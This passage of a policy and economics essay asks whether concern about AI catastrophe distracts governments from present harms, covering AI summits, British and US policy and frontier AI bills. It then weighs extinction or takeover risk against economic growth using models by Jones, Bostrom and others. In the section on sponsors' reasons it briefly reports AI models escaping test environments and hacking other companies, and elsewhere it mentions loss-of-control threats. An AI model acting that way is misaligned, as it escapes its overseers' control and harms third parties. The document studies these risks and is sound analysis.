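The Bletchley summit is the best example in support of the distraction argument. Three of its four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could deal better with misinformation, bias and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues find this division reasonable, comparing it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. The division works only if those bodies and governments then deal with the problems left to them, and no government has published an account of whether they did.

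The Paris summit fits the argument less well. The French hosts gave catastrophe much less attention than Bletchley had, but much of that attention went to investment instead of other harms. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI.

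In New Delhi, the Indian government organised its summit around "people, planet and progress". Many people in India have never used AI, so underuse is a natural first concern, but one of the summit's seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI. A summit's title and themes are weak evidence of what a government spends or enforces, but they do show what the hosts wanted other leaders to discuss. By 2025, hosts mostly wanted to discuss topics other than takeover or misinformation.

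### Britain's institute and its missing bill

A few days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers presented the change as part of a plan for economic growth.

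This is the closest case here to a government explicitly dropping a present harm in favour of more catastrophic ones. But the institute also took on fraud and child abuse images, which already have victims. The government sorted risks by how much they threatened security, which did not cleanly separate near-term problems from loss of control.

Britain was slower to pass laws against either kind of risk. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace British concern about catastrophe to around 2012, when regulators were mainly discussing bias and discrimination. Britain later held the first summit and set up the institute, but chose not to regulate how companies develop frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to change this. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025) expected the government's bill within weeks. By July, according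 to Ritchie and colleagues, the government had still not kept its promise and was weighing safety against growth and better public services.

Britain has delayed a narrow law on the most dangerous AI models, which should have passed first if catastrophe had been the government's main concern. The delay is easier to explain if ministers feared that any new rule would drive companies away. Ritchie and colleagues also think the country's laws on copyright, discrimination and AI agents need updating, so present harms had not been fully dealt with either.

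### Trump's changing statements

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had covered both kinds of risk, so revoking it reduced federal attention to both. The new administration justified the change by citing the need for American leadership in AI.

Trump's public position then changed several times in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the next day that his opposition to regulation made agreement in Congress difficult. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the *Washington Examiner* reported. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails",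 as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

In the November statements, he weighed safety against competition with China. He did not say that fear of catastrophe was keeping him from dealing with misinformation or lost jobs, though we would expect him to if the distraction argument were right.

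His administration acted more consistently than he spoke, and by the summer it was in practice approving new frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes Altman saying that OpenAI had limited one launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government cleared that model, GPT-5.6, for broad release in July. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand.

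*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December the task force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. The president calls extinction a hoax while his officials order safety audits, which is a good reason to judge leaders' priorities by more than their speeches.

### Three proposals for frontier AI

Members of Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before them in early December. Under each of them, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

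| Proposal | Main sponsor | Main control on new models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification, no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government tests and standards before release or internal use |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with takeover. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That rule would help with present harm too, since a small firm could use it if an AI agent destroyed its files.

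The July version of the FRONTIER Act is the most precise about what its sponsors left out. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also had to help make a weapon, commit what would be a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The $25 million deepfake theft from Arup would have had to be 40 times larger to reach the financial threshold, and people carried it out rather than a model acting without oversight. The definition would also exclude a deepfake that lost a candidate an election and a million layoffs.

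That narrow definition does not mean Trahan and her colleagues considered smaller harms unimportant. Their July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, but it would have preserved state laws that protect children and rules on how people and companies use AI. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

The sponsors' reasons also connect the risks. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cites models that escaped test environments and hacked other companies, as well as threats to infrastructure and public safety. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had heard about an existential threat from AI for years. He drew on near-term harms to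 argue for acting on this future one, saying that Congress had already failed to regulate social media and to stop foreign interference online, and must not fail again.

Schiff's record is a small counterexample to the distraction argument. In February 2026 he and Senator John Curtis introduced a bill that would require AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they train on (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). He introduced the MONITOR Act in December. One senator's record is weak evidence about Congress as a whole, but it shows that a legislator can take up a second AI risk without giving up the first.

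### Who is taking Congress's time

Bills about losing control of AI became more common during 2026. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models because of the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, John Kennedy also had a Senate bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill.

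None of these bills had yet taken floor time from a bill about misinformation or jobs, because none had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders to schedule theirs. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

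Distraction could still happen earlier, in committees and legislators' offices. Staff who are drafting a licensing system for frontier models can't spend those hours on a fraud bill. Bills to promote AI also take up staff time. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of proposals in both chambers either to regulate the industry or to help it grow.

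Concern about China also takes up lawmakers' time. In the week that Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, members of both chambers questioned Huang at several hearings about the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Even sponsors of safety bills appeal to competition. Supporters of the first FRONTIER Act said that America must lead the world in AI and needed uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork", according to a release from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led that version with Trahan.

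Growth and competition explain why governments did little about present harms better than fear of extinction does, judging by the evidence from summits, Britain and Washington. They also explain why governments did little about catastrophic risk until 2026. The argument that attention to catastrophe distracts from present harms may become more accurate. If Congress passes one large AI law in the next few years and it covers only frontier models, advocates for workers or voters could wait a long time for another.

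### Data that would settle it

Budgets would provide the clearest test, if governments sorted their spending on AI by purpose and published it every year. In this invented example, a ministry has €100 million for AI and concern about catastrophe then rises:

| Outcome | Present harms | Catastrophe | Growth and adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | €40m | €10m | €50m |
| Catastrophe displaces present harms | €30m | €20m | €50m |
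| Catastrophe displaces growth | €40m | €20m | €40m |
| Growth displaces both risks | €30m | €5m | €65m |

Researchers would need the amounts as well as the shares. If the whole budget doubled from €100 million to €200 million and funding for present harms rose from €40 million to €60 million, their share would fall from 40% to 30%. Some spending would be hard to classify, since a team that secures power stations against hackers also protects them against rogue AI agents. It would be better to count such work separately than to assign it to one risk.

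Legislative time is easier to study, because parliaments already publish transcripts. Researchers could count the minutes that committees spend each week, starting in 2022, on fraud, jobs, bias, loss of control and competition with China. Concern about catastrophe rose suddenly after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and again after the resignations and warnings of September. If time spent on present harms fell after each of these events and did not recover, that would be the first good evidence that the distraction argument applies to leaders. If the extra time spent on catastrophe came instead from hearings on growth or on subjects unrelated to AI, the argument would be wrong about legislators' time, at least in that parliament.

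The timing of hearings could mislead, since a committee may have planned a break or an election may have interrupted its work. Comparing several parliaments and counting the bills on each subject that reached a vote would help. Researchers could also ask committee clerks which hearings they postponed and why, which transcripts would not show.

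## How to weigh a chance of ruin against a surer loss

Hurrying AI may raise the chance of a takeover by an amount nobody can measure, but delaying it almost certainly means giving up some output. Economists have methods for comparing these losses, but the answer depends heavily on how they value survival. Under common assumptions, even unlimited wealth justifies only a modest risk of extinction, unless AI would also save a great many lives.

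### Expected loss and its weak points

Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cost $210 billion, about one year's gain for the United States by Acemoglu's low estimate. Suppose also that a takeover would destroy $100 trillion. Delaying would then have the lower expected loss if it cut the chance of takeover by more than 0.21 percentage points, because 0.21% of $100 trillion is $210 billion.

For this calculation, the leader needs to know only how much the delay would reduce the chance of takeover, not the chance itself. Nobody knows either number. One adviser might guess a reduction of 0.1 percentage points and another 0.3, and those guesses would lead to different decisions.

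The size of the loss is just as troublesome. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, and the leader valued each life at the $10 million that American agencies typically use, the loss would be $80,000 trillion. Cutting the chance of takeover by less than 0.0003 percentage points would then justify the delay. Counting people not yet born would lower the threshold further, and there is no obvious limit on how many of them to count.

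Money is also a poor measure when incomes change a lot, since an extra $1,000 benefits a rich person much less than a poor one. A better comparison would measure wealth and survival in the same unit.

### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs a chance of ruin against a surer loss by asking how much consumption people would give up for another year of life. American agencies value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times that.

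Jones then imagines an AI that makes everyone 10% richer each year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. The gain of 10% is larger, so people should keep the AI running at first. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra money. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

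How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. People would then run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a relative risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before. People would then stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

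If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so nobody should switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", but the example is useful because it shows that a difference in risk too small for any expert to detect can determine whether to use the AI for 40 years or not at all.

### A single gamble

A one-off version is easier to apply. Suppose AI either causes human extinction, with probability *p*, or permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by *m*. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, the higher consumption raises the value of each year from *v* to *v* + ln(*m*). The gamble is worth taking when (1 − *p*) × (*v* + ln(*m*)) > *v*, so the largest acceptable chance of extinction is ln(*m*) / (*v* + ln(*m*)).

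With *v* = 6 and a doubling of consumption, that is 0.69 / 6.69, or about 10%. With a risk aversion of 2, success raises the value of a year from 6 to 7 − 1/*m*, which can never exceed 7. The limits for different gains are:

| AI's effect on consumption | Limit, logarithmic utility | Limit, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% more (Acemoglu's productivity gain) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% more (Merali's productivity gain) | 2.9% | 2.7% |
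| Twice as much | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| Ten times as much | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 14.3% |

By the table's figures, someone who expects AI to raise productivity by less than 1% should accept hardly any risk of extinction for it, while someone who expects it to make everyone ten times richer can accept far more. But Jones points out that huge gains and existential risk probably come together, because an AI that powerful is also more likely to be dangerous. Leaders on either side would therefore be making a mistake if they combined the benefits of a very powerful AI with the risks of a weak one.

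These limits assume extinction, but people might survive a takeover. If they kept half the welfare that successful AI would have brought them, the limit for a doubling of consumption would rise from 7.7% to 15.4%. No one knows how well people would live under such an AI.

The table also compares AI now with no AI ever, whereas most proposals would only delay it. People with 40 years left to live would lose a fortieth as much from a one-year delay to a doubling of consumption as from giving it up for good. Under logarithmic utility, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.26 percentage points. A slowdown is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent ban, at least if AI's benefits consist only of wealth.

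### Later generations and longer lives

If AI would enrich every generation equally, counting future generations makes no difference to the single gamble, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow in proportion. But people usually get richer over time even without AI, so a child born in 2100 may gain little from a boom in 2030 and would still lose everything if humanity died out.

Suppose AI doubles consumption for people alive now, while later generations would be that rich anyway. With a risk aversion of 2, the largest acceptable risk of ruin is 7.7% if a leader counts only people alive now. It falls to 3.8% if the leader also counts an equal number of future people, and to 0.7% with ten times as many future people.

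Jones gets a similar result from a fuller model, in which consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. Including that growth halves the highest chance of ruin worth accepting for unlimited wealth, from 14.3% to 7.1%. Giving more weight to the future lowers it to 3.1%, and giving the future full weight lowers it to zero.

Longer lives have the opposite effect. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, Jones's limit would be 4.9%. If it also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the limit would be 29%. Extra wealth is worth less as people get richer, but a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

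Surprisingly, when Jones gives more weight to the future and also assumes that AI halves the death rate, the limit on acceptable extinction risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler case, if the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, twice as many people are alive at any time. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction for that.

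That conclusion holds only if people would never get the longer lives any other way. If slower and safer research would produce the same medicine 30 years later, most future generations would have it without the gamble. Concern for the distant future would then be a reason for patience again.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest argument based on lives saved. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

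His simplest model assumes that people live 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If success adds only 20 years to the original 40, the limit is 33.3%.

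People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. In Bostrom's model 2.5% of people die each year of other causes, so waiting pays only while the danger falls fast enough to make up for those deaths. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
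| 5% | A tenth | None | None |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | A hundredth | None | 29 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | Half | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

In the second row, the first year of safety research cuts the risk from 20% to about 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year. An immediate launch would probably have killed a fifth of them anyway, so the loss from waiting is also about two points, and a long wait gains almost nothing.

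However, the model overstates how many people die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. An average of 40 remaining years doesn't mean that a fortieth of people die every year, since most deaths come late in life. With a death rate near 1%, the best wait in the second row would be several years instead of eight months.

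Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before wide use. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push research into secret or military projects. Competition makes his plan harder to carry out, because the developer would have to stop just when launching would be most profitable.

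A patient chooses surgery for themselves, and other people survive if it goes wrong. Bostrom's model counts only expected years of life, and in a footnote he says the risk can also be read as the share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain would be acceptable if it let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Few people would agree, which suggests that life expectancy leaves out something important about fairness and consent.

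Bostrom's analysis also covers only people who already exist. He notes that very long delays can be best for someone who cares about all future people, as he argued in 2003. Among people alive today, the old and sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, though not all of them feel that way. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

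Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that standing still also carries risk if a dangerous technology already exists. Growth can bring protective technology sooner and make societies willing to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero. This is a good argument against stopping all progress, but it doesn't show that AI companies are moving at the safest speed.

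### How much to spend on safety

Leaders can also pay to make AI safer without deciding when to launch it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, again values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person ($85,000). Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

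His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output on it would remove a quarter. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about a future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output.

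For the United States, 15.8% of output is about $4.7 trillion a year, and it is hard to see how safety researchers could use that much. But spending can include forgone output, as it did in the pandemic. Delaying AI by one year would cost about 0.5% of output, on the rough estimate from Merali's figures. That is small by comparison, but it would be worth spending only if the delay reduced the risk.

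The model's weakest assumption is how well spending reduces the risk, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of runs. In a third of runs it was zero, usually because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. In the main example, optimal spending would also fall to zero if the risk were 0.1%, or if money were one-fifth as effective.

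Even correctly weighing the risks to society may not change what companies do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms race to build AGI even when they can expect to be worse off if they achieve it. In a lecture to economists, an Australian minister said that markets and governments are both likely to spend too little on preventing extinction, since much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations (Australian Treasury, 2026).

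### Dividing effort between two losses

A leader who believes takeover is the greater danger must still decide how much effort to leave for other problems. Suppose a ministry has one unit of effort, such as a year of its staff's time, and that devoting *x* units to a risk cuts the expected loss from *L* to *L* × e^(−*kx*), the same kind of curve that Jones uses. A higher *k* means that the same effort removes more of the loss. When *k* is 5, the full unit removes over 99% of the loss, and when *k* is 1, it removes 63%.

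The ministry does best when its last hour of work on each problem prevents the same amount of harm. If the expected loss is 10 from takeover and 1 from misinformation, takeover's share of the effort must be larger than misinformation's by ln(10)/*k*. When *k* is 5, the difference is 0.46, so the ministry should spend 73% of its effort on takeover and 27% on misinformation. When *k* is 1, the difference would have to be 2.3, which is more than all the effort available, so the ministry should spend all of its effort on takeover.

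| *k* | Best share for takeover | Loss left with the best split | Loss left if takeover gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 100% | 4.68 | 4.68 |

If effort reduces the larger loss quickly, the ministry soon prevents most of it and can then do more good elsewhere. If progress is slow, it is still the larger loss after a year's work. Two ministers could therefore agree that takeover is ten times worse and still rationally divide their staff differently, because they disagree about how quickly effort reduces the risk.

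Effort may reduce one risk more than the other. If *k* is 5 for misinformation but 0.1 for takeover, the ministry should spend about a third of its time on misinformation and the rest on takeover. If nothing it does affects takeover, it should spend all its time on misinformation. A bank's chief executive may be in roughly that position.

The curve assumes that the first hour of work is always the most useful and that work on one risk doesn't affect the other. Either assumption can be wrong. A new safety team might achieve little until it has enough people and computers, so a small share of the budget could be wasted. And if a measure such as outside testing helps with both risks, the ministry should count both benefits before dividing the rest of the budget.

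### Discounting, guesswork and tiny probabilities

Many economists discount the future, so a loss decades away counts for less than an equal loss this year. At 3% a year, a catastrophe 75 years from now counts for only 11% of its full size. This is a serious objection to giving takeover priority if takeover is distant, but a much weaker one if it could happen within ten years, because the loss then keeps at least 74% of its weight.

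Discounting also reduces the benefits of hurrying, because most of them lie in the future. In Bostrom's table, discounting never shortens the wait, and when the risk is 50% and falls by a hundredth a year, it changes an immediate launch to a 29-year delay. The effect can reverse if AI would make life much better as well as longer, because impatient people then want the better life sooner.

Müller and Spielkamp also raise a deeper objection, that the probabilities in these sums are guesses. But leaders cannot avoid the problem by refusing to calculate, because if they carry on at full speed, they are also assuming that the risk is low enough. They can at least work out which probability would change their decision, then ask whether the evidence puts the risk clearly above or below it.

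Carl Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that many precautions are justified if the risk exceeds some low value, even without an exact figure. This reasoning works well for cheap measures, but an expensive slowdown has a higher threshold. Forecasts of AI catastrophe range from under 0.1% to 10%, depending on the date and the pace of progress, so reasonable estimates may fall on either side of that threshold.

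In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) looks for a policy that limits both the monthly chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI and how late each advance may arrive. The policy must meet both limits for every estimate of how well safety research works that a regulator can't rule out, not just for a single best guess.

Under his policy, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Its computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that starts a year late needs only a quarter of the usual share for development and can use the rest for safety.

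In Gan's example, the policy brings the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and leaves leaders to judge whether the trade is worthwhile. The 75% is an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project, and the policy still depends on safety research having some minimum effectiveness. If that research might be useless, no policy can guarantee limits on both the risk and the lost services.

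Müller and Spielkamp also object that if future people are counted, almost any probability, however small, can decide the matter. For example, an adviser could claim that a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10 quadrillion future lives, which gives an expected benefit of 10,000 lives. If a rival project looked better, the adviser could always make up a larger number of future people.

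Shulman and Thornley reply that governments should base their policy on people alive today. The same project would then save an expected 0.008 lives, and the ministry could ignore it. They say the argument from future generations "overshoots", because following it would require extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive will think their approach justifies too little protection. They suggest that such people persuade voters to pay for more, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover.

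Unlimited stakes can also justify recklessness. Under logarithmic utility, a chance of infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and prefers a risk aversion above 1, which limits how much wealth can be worth. A leader who caps the value of the future to dismiss far-fetched disasters should be equally wary of far-fetched riches.

The chance of takeover may not be tiny. Drawing on published estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster at about 1% over the next decade. That is around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, which governments already spend heavily to reduce. If the chance that AI kills everyone were only one in a million, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be 8,000. At $10 million a life, preventing them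 would be worth $80 billion, which is enough to justify a good deal of safety research but not a delay that costs $210 billion.
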